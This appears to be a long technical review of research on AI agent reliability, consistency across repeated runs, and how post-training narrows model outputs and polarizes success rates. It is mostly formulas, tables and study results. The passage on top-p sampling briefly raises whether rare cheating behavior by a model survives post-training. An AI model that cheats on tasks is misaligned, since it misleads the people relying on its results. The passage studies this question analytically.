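An agent may take dozens of actions in a task, and an early difference can change the ones that follow. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by running 15 models five times on each task. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released these models between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tests used 165 tasks from GAIA, which asks an assistant to browse the web and work with files, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that remained after faulty ones were removed. In the τ-bench tasks, the agent handles requests from simulated customers.

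They measured outcome consistency from the share of successful runs on each task, p̂:

outcome consistency = average of (2p̂ - 1)² over tasks

Multiplying this out gives 1 - 4p̂(1 - p̂) for each task, so the measure runs from 0 to 1 and falls as the within-prompt variance, p̂(1 - p̂), rises. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two.

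Outcome consistency was low in all the models. Agents often failed at tasks they had completed on another run, and the newest models were not reliably better on both benchmarks. Agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order of those actions. For example, an agent adding a feature to a program might always edit files and run tests, but sometimes write the tests first and sometimes last.

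Rabanser and colleagues also combined consistency with two other properties into an overall score. One was robustness to tool failures, changes in data formats and reworded instructions, and the other was how well an agent's stated confidence matched its results. Over 24 months of model releases, this score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task, so their runs differ more. The formula may also explain the result, because it scores consistent failure as highly as consistent success. A small model that completes each task 10% of the time has an expected variance of 0.09 per task and a consistency of 0.64. A larger model that completes each task 60% of the time has an expected variance of 0.24 and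 a consistency of 0.04, although most users would prefer it. Some models were more consistent on the hardest GAIA tasks, probably because they failed at them every time.

The sampling settings may also favor smaller models. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting and ran with their defaults. If more of the larger models were reasoning models, they had a source of randomness that many smaller ones lacked. When the measure of reliability also included robustness and confidence, larger models were still more reliable on average. The study shows that greater size did not make agents' outcomes much steadier, but not that it made them less steady.

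### At least one success or all successes

Developers often report how frequently a model succeeds in at least one of k runs, written pass@k. In 2024, Yao and colleagues introduced a stricter measure with τ-bench, the chance that all k runs succeed, written pass^k. If each run succeeds independently with probability s, then

pass@k = 1 - (1 - s)^k

pass^k = s^k

An agent that succeeds on 90% of runs is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight runs, but has only a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight. The chance of at least one success is the useful measure for a programmer who can test eight attempts and keep one that works, while a company whose agent handles refunds without supervision needs to know how often all eight succeed.

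The 43% figure applies to an agent that has the same success rate on every task. The table shows three agents that each have an overall success rate of 90%. The second agent's success rates follow the beta distribution that Wang found to fit benchmark accuracies well.

| Success rate by task | One run | At least one of eight | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | over 99.99% | 43% |
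| Beta distribution | 90% | 98% | 76% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |

An agent's pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and its pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. The two measures are closer together when the agent is more polarized, meaning that it tends to either succeed almost every time or fail almost every time on a given prompt. With two runs, the gap on a prompt with success rate s is exactly 2s(1 - s), or twice the within-prompt variance. A developer who publishes both measures therefore shows how much of the failure comes from chance, which readers can't tell from either one alone.

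### Easy questions asked many times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families. Each family contains one original question and three close variants that change details such as names or layout. At least three of four people had to solve the original. Every prompt also had to cause at least one failure in a panel of recent models, so the exam overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general.

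The researchers tested 18 models six times on each prompt, and estimated from these six runs how often four runs would all succeed. If a model gets c of six runs right, the share of possible sets of four runs that are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model with five correct runs out of six scores 5/15, or 33%, on that prompt.

The best five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Their average score fell to 86% when they had to answer all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, 16 correct answers in total. Most of this drop comes from requiring success on all four prompts. On a single prompt, the same models got all four runs right 94% to 97.5% of the time, on average only about one percentage point below their single-try accuracy. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall from a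 perfect score came from prompts a model failed in all six runs, and the other half from prompts it sometimes got right.

The published scores also let us check whether stronger models fail more consistently. The chance that four runs all fail is 1 - pass@4. Dividing this by the chance that one run fails gives the share of failures that would recur in all three of three more runs of the same prompt. The table compares models from the same release, with the smaller or cheaper ones first.

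| Model | One run fails | All four runs fail | Failures that recur three more times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.4% | 10.6% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 8.3% | 5.5% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8.8% | 5.8% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3.2% | 2.1% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4.4% | 3.0% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 25.2% | 14.6% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.2% | 2.0% | 63% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.7% | 1.6% | 59% |
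| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.2% | 2.1% | 95% |

GPT-6 Astra failed about an eighth as often as GPT-6 Luna, but its failures were only slightly more likely to recur. In the Claude models, the share of failures that recurred hardly changed. GPT-6.2 Astra is the exception. Almost all its failures recurred, which is close to the all-or-nothing pattern, but that result depends on about a dozen prompts and could easily change with a different set of questions. The developers don't publish the sizes of these models, and a recurring failure in this table need not be the same wrong answer each time. Still, the comparison suggests that stronger models fail much less often, but that their remaining failures are not generally more or less consistent.

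More reasoning helped models answer correctly on every attempt, mainly in tasks involving text and symbols. When Kelly and colleagues lowered the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score for answering correctly in all 16 attempts fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. This agrees with the study by Hägele and colleagues, in which larger reasoning budgets helped slightly. It is also another reason not to attribute models' inconsistency to the long reasoning they produce on difficult questions.

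A failure that recurs in every run can still be narrow. Among the 12 best models, in most families with any failure, the model failed on only one prompt and solved the other three in all six runs. In one spatial-reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same prompt, while the other three prompts caused few failures. Error-incoherence would count such a failure as bias because it recurs every time the prompt is run. But a model that always answers three nearly identical questions correctly does not lack the ability in general, and its mistake on the fourth is poor evidence that it pursues a wrong goal.

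## How much does post-training narrow the outputs?

Post-training typically cuts the number of plausible next tokens by half or more, and it usually makes a model's answers more similar in meaning. Which training stage causes most of the narrowing depends on the training recipe. A model with fewer plausible next tokens can still vary in what it does.

### The branching factor

In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured narrowing with a quantity called the branching factor. For outputs of N tokens whose distribution has an entropy of H nats, it is

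branching factor = exp(H / N)

All the texts a model could write form a tree that splits at each token. If every split had B equally likely branches, the tree would have B^N ends after N tokens, and its branching factor would be B. Real trees split unevenly, so their branching factor is the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same average entropy. Braverman and colleagues used the same quantity, which they called perplexity, for long texts generated by GPT-2.

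Differences in branching factor compound with each token. A five-token continuation has the equivalent of about 250,000 equally likely possibilities at a branching factor of 12, but only 2.5 at 1.2. Even a branching factor of 1.2, if it holds for 100 tokens, allows the equivalent of about 80 million equally likely texts.

Yang and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, drawing 50 outputs per prompt at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. The tasks included exam questions, news articles, stories and continuations of random strings. The base models' branching factor was roughly two to five times that of the post-trained models, and ten times at the start of some outputs (12 versus 1.2).

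The branching factor also tended to fall as an output grew longer, in both base and post-trained models. To test whether post-training causes this decline, the researchers replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of an output with random ones and let the model continue. In both kinds of model, the branching factor jumped and then fell again. Models therefore tend to narrow as they continue their own text, and post-training mainly lowers the overall level of the branching factor.

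Unexpected information can widen the outputs again. In one test, a model acting as an agent received a message saying either that its plan was working or that something had gone wrong, such as a cart blocking a warehouse robot's path. Messages about problems raised the branching factor of the next step, though less in heavily post-trained models. An agent that behaves consistently on routine tasks may be less consistent when something unexpected happens.

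### Post-training compared with size

Yang and colleagues ranked four influences on the branching factor: post-training, model size, model generation (Llama 2 or Llama 3) and prompt complexity, such as the number of worked examples. For each influence, they averaged the absolute differences in branching factor between its settings, then divided that average by the sum of all four averages. Post-training had the largest share on every task, at around 80% or more. Size and prompt complexity came next on exam questions and news, while model generation came second on stories and a task with banned words.

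This ranking depends on which models the researchers compared and how. They compared models of 8 or 13 billion parameters with models of 70 billion, and a wider range could have shown a larger effect of size. The method also uses differences rather than ratios, so a fall from 12 to 6 in base models counts 30 times as much as a fall from 1.4 to 1.2 in post-trained ones. Any effect of size among post-trained models therefore has little influence on the ranking. The ranking of model generation is even less certain, because Llama 2 and Llama 3 divide text into tokens differently, which alone changes the branching factor.

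Size looks more important when we measure how consistently a model answers. Yang and colleagues sampled answers to 200 science and mathematics questions from MMLU at temperature 0.6, letting the models reason first. The next table gives the standard deviation of single-answer accuracy, in percentage points. The last column shows how much of its accuracy each model lost when the researchers raised the temperature to 1 and turned off top-p.

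| Model | Accuracy | Standard deviation | Branching factor | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 54.0% | 36.4 | 1.35 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 63.0% | 31.5 | 1.31 | 20% |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 78.0% | 27.8 | 1.31 | 19% |
| Llama 3 70B, post-trained | 78.5% | 16.4 | 1.28 | 3% |

Going from 8B to 70B lowered the standard deviation by 8.6 points in the base models and 15.2 points in the post-trained ones. Post-training lowered it by 4.9 points at 8B and 11.4 at 70B. Size had the larger effect in this test, although the 8B and 70B models come from different releases. The 70B base model also lost slightly less accuracy at the higher temperature than the post-trained 8B model. Yang and colleagues conclude that sampling settings barely matter for post-trained models, but that describes the 70B model much better than the 8B one.

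Training on long reasoning also affected the spread. An 8B Llama model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a standard deviation of 27.1, about the same as the 70B base model's.

The standard deviations for the two 70B models are so large that they must describe single questions, because accuracy over 200 independent questions would have a standard deviation of at most 3.5 points. Squaring them gives a within-prompt variance of roughly 0.08 for the base model and 0.03 for the post-trained one. Total variance depends only on overall accuracy, and the models were almost equally accurate, so it is about 0.17 for both. Post-training must therefore have raised the between-prompt variance by making the model more consistently right on some questions and more consistently wrong on others.

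Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, found no general relationship between model size and variability. They ran each benchmark 16 to 128 times at temperature 1 and measured how much the total score varied between runs. On a corrected version of MMLU, the largest model varied least in both families they tested, Qwen2 and Yi-1.5. But on the programming test HumanEval, the standard deviation rose from 2.1 points for Qwen2 0.5B to 4.7 for Qwen2 7B. Accuracy also rose, from 11% to 48%, which may explain the increase, since variance is highest at 50% accuracy.

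After further training on preferences, Llama 3 8B Instruct's scores varied less between runs on several benchmarks. The tested versions came from other researchers, who had used six different training methods. Two of the methods lowered accuracy on MMLU, so steadier scores did not always come with more correct answers.

### Which stage narrows most?

Developers often post-train a model in stages, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Next comes preference training, which either uses a reward model to score answers for reinforcement learning or trains the model on the preferences directly, as in direct preference optimization (DPO). Some developers then add reinforcement learning on tasks where software can check the answers.

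Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early systematic comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. After reinforcement learning from human preferences, the summaries of a given post varied much less in wording and meaning than after supervised fine-tuning alone. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. The researchers saw the same trends in OPT models of five sizes.

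Kirk and colleagues found that a stronger penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model during reinforcement learning reduced the variety of outputs further. In theory, a stronger penalty should preserve more of the fine-tuned model's variety. The theory describes the optimum, so one possible explanation is that their training runs ended far from it.

Later work shows that supervised fine-tuning can cause most of the narrowing. Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor after each training stage of OLMo 2, whose developers published the intermediate models. On a story-writing task, supervised fine-tuning reduced it by 42.3% at 7B and DPO by 20.5%. At 13B, DPO had the larger effect, reducing it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for supervised fine-tuning. In a second set of models, from the RLHFlow and OpenRLHF projects, supervised fine-tuning cut the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35.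 Either DPO or reinforcement learning with a reward model then brought it to 2.17. A version of DPO that repeatedly collected preferences on the model's newest outputs kept more of the spread. All these results come from one task with 11 story plots, so the difference between 7B and 13B is weak evidence that size determines which stage narrows the outputs more.

The training data may explain more of the narrowing. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares three ways of post-training the same 7B base model, Olmo 3. The Think models were first fine-tuned on reasoning generated by two other models. The Instruct models started from the fine-tuned Think model and were then fine-tuned on a broader mix of examples. Both then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement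 learning. The table shows the change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | -62% | -4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | -38% | -23% | -5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | -7% | 93% |

Think lost 62% of its diversity when it was trained on the two models' reasoning, which left less for DPO to remove. Instruct lost more during DPO, after its supervised stage had regained a median of 40% of the diversity that the fine-tuned Think model had lost. Training on more varied examples can therefore make a model's outputs more diverse again. Think and Instruct still ended with about the same diversity. Turning off Think's reasoning did not restore diversity, and it made the model less accurate on hard tasks.

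The RL-Zero models kept most of their diversity even though their training did not penalize moving away from the base model. But they solved only 50% to 61% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, compared with 93% for Think, so they were probably still far from the concentrated optimum that theory predicts.

Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers only, under 10% of the loss remained on HumanEval, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and 83% on a test of following formatting instructions.

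Studies disagree about whether supervised fine-tuning reduces diversity. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), a study by Liu found that supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After DPO, 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions produced answers with only one meaning. The choice of measure may contribute to the disagreement. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates the diversity of next-token predictions from that of whole outputs, and reports that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently. The branching factor measures the diversity of next-token predictions, while semantic diversity is a measure of whole outputs.

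### A few words can narrow a base model

Yang and colleagues suspected that post-training mostly steers a model toward narrow continuations that the base model already contains. To test this, they had the base version of Llama 3 70B answer users' requests. Whenever the base model's most likely next token had a low probability, the post-trained 8B model supplied one word. Most of these words came near the beginning of the answer. The base model's branching factor then dropped quickly, though more slowly on MMLU questions.

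Random tokens made the branching factor rise, so the drop depends on which words the model has to continue from. An opening such as "Sure" makes a helpful answer likely, and helpful answers vary less than the full range of text that could follow the prompt on a web page. However, the small model supplied words where the large one was uncertain, which may have lowered the branching factor regardless of their style. The drop shows that base models can produce narrow text in the right context, but post-training may also change other things.

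### Narrow examples and typical answers

Supervised fine-tuning should give a model the spread of its example answers, and answers written by two similar models have little of it.

Preference training may narrow outputs because people like what is familiar. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) calls this typicality bias and reports that annotators in preference datasets systematically favor more typical text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that annotators favor answers to which a base model assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct, so a reward model that learned their preferences perfectly would learn the bias too.

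The formula for the optimum of reinforcement learning shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose annotators' liking for typical text adds α ln p0(y) to the reward of each output y, where p0(y) is the output's probability under the starting model. If outputs are otherwise equally good, the optimum is proportional to

p0(y)^(1 + α/β)

where β is again the strength of the penalty. This resembles lowering the temperature, but it acts on whole texts instead of single tokens. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6. If there are two possible answers, one with a probability of 60% rises to 92%, and one with a probability of 5% almost vanishes.

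The bias can also change what a model does. Suppose again that a model can refuse in four ways, each with 15% probability, and comply in one way, with 40% probability. With an exponent of 6, its refusal rate falls from 60% to about 1%, even though annotators have no preference between refusing and complying. The rate falls because annotators prefer the most typical text, and each wording of the refusal is less likely than the one way of complying.

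Typicality bias can't directly explain the loss of diversity during supervised fine-tuning, which uses no preference data. It may still contribute indirectly when the example answers come from models that were trained on preferences. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that models' outputs can also be too varied, since on some datasets they vary more than the human text they should match.

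### Similar answers from different models

If developers train on similar data and preferences, their models may also become more like each other. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind* with 100 open-ended requests from real users. They drew 50 answers per request from each model and compared the answers' embeddings on a scale where identical answers score 1. The main results cover 25 models. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced identical mottos for a self-help page.

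These scores overstate how often the ideas are the same. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* compares answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Of these pairs, 20% to 32% also scored above 0.8, because they share a topic, a format and a style. Pairs in the original study passed that mark two to three times as often, so those shared features don't explain all of the similarity. Models did favor one idea in the original study's best-known example, where 90% of the metaphors for time in 43 of the models included a river. But people have used the same metaphor since antiquity, and neither study has a human comparison. Both studies also compare finished models rather than training stages, so they can't show how much of the similarity comes from post-training.

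### Does narrower wording mean narrower behavior?

The branching factor can fall a long way without any change in a particular behavior. The entropy of a model's texts splits into two parts:

entropy of texts = entropy of the behavior + average entropy of texts once the behavior is known

A yes-or-no behavior contributes at most 0.69 nats to the total entropy of a model's output, and it does so when it occurs 50% of the time. A 500-token output with a branching factor of 1.2 has a total entropy of 91 nats. If a model went from refusing half the time to never refusing and nothing else changed, its branching factor would fall only from 1.2 to about 1.198. A behavior that occurs 1% of the time contributes 0.056 nats, which is too little to notice in the branching factor.

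Top-p sampling, like greedy decoding, can hide rare behaviors. Yang and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both used top-p 0.9 in their main tests. This setting would remove a cheating token with a probability of 5% if the only alternative had 95%. These studies therefore provide little evidence about whether post-training removes behaviors that are already rare.

For very short answers, the wording and the behavior are nearly the same thing. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when asked to choose evenly among several options, post-trained models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. For some requests, the logits of the top options differed by more than 14 nats. Even at a temperature of 2, a gap of 14 nats gives odds of about 1,100 to 1 in favor of the top option. The paper attributes the uneven choices to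 instruction tuning.

In longer answers, wording, meaning and behavior can change in different directions. Karouzos and colleagues found that the Think model's stories used more varied words than the base model's (lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80) but were more similar in meaning (semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20). Kirk and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made summaries more alike in wording and meaning but did not noticeably change how often they contradicted each other.

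Two answers can be alike in most respects and still take opposite sides, so counting contradictions measures behavior more directly than measuring similarity does. On questions about contested values, the Think model lost 78% of its semantic diversity, yet its answers to the same question contradicted each other more often than they agreed. The Instruct model's answers mostly agreed. Judged by semantic diversity alone, the two models would have seemed similarly narrow. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the Think model was expressing several legitimate views or was just inconsistent.

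Narrowing can also make a model's errors more consistent. On TruthfulQA, taking the most frequent of 16 answers was less accurate than taking a single greedy answer for all the Olmo 3 models. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to models settling on the misconception that a question invites. If they are right, a narrower model repeats the error more often.

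## Do rare behaviors end up at zero or at one?

Post-training pushes many per-prompt success rates toward zero or one, but a behavior that starts out rare can stay rare. What happens to it depends mainly on how often it appears during training and whether the reward favors it.

### Success rates before and after post-training

The most direct evidence comes from running the same tasks many times on a base model and on its post-trained version. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does this for 14 pairs of open models with 3 to 35 billion parameters. The models worked as agents on the benchmarks BFCL and ACEBench, which test the use of software tools, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each model attempted each task 128 times. The table gives the results for Gemma 4 31B.

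| Benchmark | Model | Never solved | Sometimes solved | Always solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | Base | 9.5% | 90.5% | 0% |
| BFCL | Post-trained | 16.5% | 9.5% | 74.0% |
| WebShop | Base | 12.4% | 87.6% | 0% |
| WebShop | Post-trained | 44.0% | 30.0% | 26.0% |
| ACEBench | Base | 5.8% | 93.8% | 0.4% |
| ACEBench | Post-trained | 8.6% | 6.5% | 84.9% |

The base model solved most tasks on some attempts and not on others, but after post-training most tasks had the same outcome on every attempt. On WebShop, the post-trained model succeeded on about 40% of attempts, which gives a total variance of 0.24. Only 30% of the tasks had mixed outcomes, each with a within-prompt variance of at most 0.25. The average within-prompt variance was therefore at most about 0.075, less than a third of the total.

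"Never" here means no success in 128 attempts, which is compatible with a success rate of up to about 2.3%. A task whose success rate fell from 5% to 1% would have a 28% chance of showing no successes. The sampling settings (a temperature of 0.4 or 0.7, with top-p at 0.95) also suppress rare outcomes, but raising the temperature to 1.3 barely changed the results for the post-trained Gemma 4 31B, so a low temperature is probably not the main cause.

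The base models also ran with a different prompt and a more lenient parser for their tool calls, because they otherwise failed many tasks just because of formatting. These differences don't explain the gap on WebShop, since the post-trained Gemma solved only 54% of the tasks at least once in 32 attempts with the base model's setup, while the base model solved 78%.

Oh and colleagues prove what polarization costs someone who can retry. For a task with success rate p and a budget of K attempts, they define the value of retrying as

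Σ_(k=1 to K-1) [(1 - p)^k - (1 - p)^K]

The value of retrying is the expected number of failures before the first success, averaged over tasks, with a run counted as zero if the model doesn't succeed within K attempts. A task adds nothing to this average when p, the model's chance of solving it on a single attempt, is zero or one, because retrying then changes nothing. If post-training moves p to zero or one on a randomly chosen fraction λ of tasks and leaves the rest alone, the average value of retrying falls by the same fraction.

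Accuracy can rise while coverage (the share of tasks solved at least once) falls. Suppose a base model succeeds on 20% of attempts at every task. Post-training then raises the success rate to one on 20% of the tasks, lowers it to zero on 40%, and leaves the rest unchanged. Accuracy rises to 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 28%, although the model can no longer solve 40% of the tasks. The theorem assumes that success rates move to zero or one, so it explains the loss of coverage but not why the rates move.

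### Larger models have more to lose

The effect on coverage changes with size. The next table covers the four Gemma 4 models on WebShop.

| Size | Never solved, base | Never solved, post-trained | Always solved, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 51.4% | 34.8% | 11.4% |
| 12B | 22.0% | 45.4% | 14.0% |
| 26B | 23.6% | 53.2% | 17.2% |
| 31B | 12.4% | 44.0% | 26.0% |

Post-training reduced the share of tasks that the 4B model never solved and increased that share for the three larger models. Oh and colleagues attribute the small model's gain to basic skills such as writing well-formed tool calls. The larger base models already solved most tasks occasionally, so there were more tasks they could stop solving. The 31B base model overtook its post-trained version after about three attempts per task, while the 4B base model had not caught up after 128.

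Other families show a similar contrast between small and large models, but its strength varies. After post-training, Qwen3.5 35B solved only 3.2% of the WebShop tasks on every attempt and still had mixed outcomes on 71.4%. On BFCL, every Gemma model except the 31B had a smaller share of tasks that it never solved after post-training. Developers don't disclose their full training recipes, so these comparisons can't show how much of the difference comes from size.

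A smaller experiment tests reinforcement learning alone. Oh and colleagues used PPO, a standard algorithm, to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to solve Sokoban puzzles, in which the player pushes a box onto a target. Success on a single attempt rose from 20.7% to 46.5%, while the share of puzzles solved at least once in 128 attempts fell from 76.6% to 55.0%. They then repeated the training with a higher sampling temperature on puzzles the model kept failing and a lower one on those it usually solved. In this run, the two figures were 61.1% and 69.7%, so part of the loss was avoidable.

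### Why successes can disappear

At the theoretical optimum of reinforcement learning, a reward for success raises the success rate on every prompt, so a success rate that falls toward zero needs another explanation.

One possibility is that prompts compete, because a single network has to handle all of them. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) represents a model as a mixture of strategies shared across prompts. If the model uses strategy j with probability w_j, and that strategy solves prompt x with probability q_xj, then

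success rate on x = Σ_j w_j q_xj

Suppose strategy A solves 80% of the prompts, strategy B solves the other 20%, and the model uses each strategy half the time. Its accuracy is 50% on every prompt. If training raises the use of A to 95%, average accuracy rises to 77%, but accuracy on B's prompts falls from 50% to 5%. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* proves that once strategies specialize, every update that raises average accuracy lowers the success rate on some prompt. The proof assumes that training only changes how often the model uses fixed strategies. A model that learned to choose the right strategy for each prompt could avoid the trade-off.

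The training algorithm also affects which prompts improve. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) draws a group of answers to each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. If every answer to a prompt fails, that prompt contributes nothing to the update. RLOO is a related method that maximizes average reward directly.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes an alternative, MaxRL, which aims to maximize the average of ln p instead of p. It uses the expansion

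ln p = -[(1 - p) + (1 - p)² / 2 + (1 - p)³ / 3 + ...]

in which (1 - p)^k is the chance that k attempts all fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. MaxRL keeps the first T terms, where T grows with the number of answers drawn per prompt. In practice, this means dividing the update by the number of successful answers in the group, not by the size of the group.

Each objective multiplies the gradient of a prompt's success rate p by a weight w(p). That gradient is proportional to p(1 - p), so the table gives w(p) × p(1 - p) as a rough measure of how much a prompt affects training.

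| Objective | Weight w(p) | Signal at p = 1% | Signal at p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 1 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| GRPO | 1 / √(p(1 - p)) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| MaxRL, T = 16 | (1 - (1 - p)^16) / p | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Exact maximum likelihood | 1 / p | 0.99 | 0.50 |

RLOO and GRPO drove per-prompt success rates toward zero and one, but MaxRL kept them widely spread throughout training, so rewarding correct answers does not always push success rates to the extremes. MaxRL also had higher coverage than both the base model and the GRPO-trained model in seven of eight tests with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

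Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, measured the same effect in log-odds. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base to repair software and fitted

new log-odds = Λ + ν × old log-odds + noise

Λ is a shift that all prompts share, and ν measures whether training spreads the rates apart. In theory, prompts with the same reward advantage gain the same log-odds at the optimum, so ν should be 1. It was 1.23 with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the spread of rewards in a group. With MaxRL and another method that gives more weight to hard tasks, it was about 1 or slightly lower.

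The next table shows what that difference would do with an assumed shift of Λ = 2.

| Starting rate | New rate, ν = 1 | New rate, ν = 1.23 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.07% | 0.009% |
| 1% | 6.9% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 65% | 57% |
| 50% | 88% | 88% |

Stretching holds back the rarest successes most, and below a certain starting rate it makes them rarer even though the average improves.

Much of the change came from training on other prompts, so a behavior's rate on a prompt can change a great deal even if the model never trains on it. Decugis and colleagues found that average success rose from 44% to 77% on tasks the model had never trained on, and from 44% to 74% on the training tasks.

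### Do rare correct answers become rarer?

In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math with GRPO on competition mathematics and drew 256 answers to each of 500 test questions before and after training. Of the questions with 65 to 128 correct answers before training, 83.3% had more than 128 afterwards. Of those that started with one to four, 61.1% stayed in that range and 16.7% dropped to none.

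Kim and colleagues conclude that training improves performance on the easier questions but worsens it on the hardest. If all eight answers to a hard question are wrong, only the easier questions in the batch determine the update, which may lower the probability of the correct answer to the hard question.

Sampling noise alone could produce the drop to zero. If a question's true rate is 1 in 256, there is a 37% chance of no correct answers in the next 256, even if the model does not change. At 2, 3 and 4 in 256, the chances are 13%, 5% and 2%. The model dropped to no correct answers on 16.7% of these questions, which is close to what repeating the test on the same model might give. Among the training questions, the average success rate in this group rose by 0.6 percentage points. The experiment gives good evidence that rare correct answers mostly stayed rare, but not that they became rarer.

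### When training finds a rare behavior

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing one film quotation about a box of chocolates. They measured how often the models produced it in 10,000 samples before and after training. For some runs, they first fine-tuned the model on the quotation to raise the starting rate.

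| Model | Before | After | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | +10.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | +3.1 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | none |
| Qwen2-1.5B, fine-tuned first | 7.96% | 92.5% | +5.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned first | 42.8% | 100% | unknown |

The starting rate predicted the outcome better than size did. Qwen3-8B, the largest model, never learned the quotation without help, while Qwen2-1.5B learned it easily once its starting rate was 8%. The unequal changes in log-odds suggest that the runs with low starting rates stopped far from the theoretical optimum, although the models also differ in other ways.

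Partial credit can help a model learn a rare behavior. When Clay and colleagues also rewarded text that resembled the quotation, Qwen3-1.7B ended near 50% instead of 10%. On a competition math problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 3.9% to 10.2% when only the right answer earned credit, and to 92.2% when correct intermediate steps did too.

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) used a simple text game to look for how often a behavior must succeed before training picks it up. A key opens a chest four times in five, but occasionally the lock has changed and only another tool works. After two failures with the key, switching tools is more likely to work. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games, so they controlled how often the models saw a player switch. They then trained the models with GRPO.

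What mattered was the number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch tools and win. If a single attempt does so with probability q and each group contains N attempts, then

expected successful groups = Σ over groups of [1 - (1 - q)^N]

Across 400 runs, the chance of learning to switch was 10% with about 10 expected successful groups, 50% with 35 and 90% with 80. The researchers can compute the expected number of successful groups from the base model before any reinforcement learning.

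When a winning behavior's probability q is small, 35 successful groups take about 35/q attempts. That would be about 35,000 attempts at a probability of 0.1% and 3.5 million at 0.001%, so whether a behavior is too rare to learn depends on the length of training. When the switch appeared in at most 1 of 232 relevant decisions in the training games, none of 90 runs learned it. With four to eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level did.

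When a run did not learn the switch, training made it even rarer. The key usually worked, so training kept reinforcing it and cut the other tool's small probability by a quarter to a half. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao et al., 2025) found a related kind of convergence, in which reinforcement learning settled on one of the output formats from pretraining.

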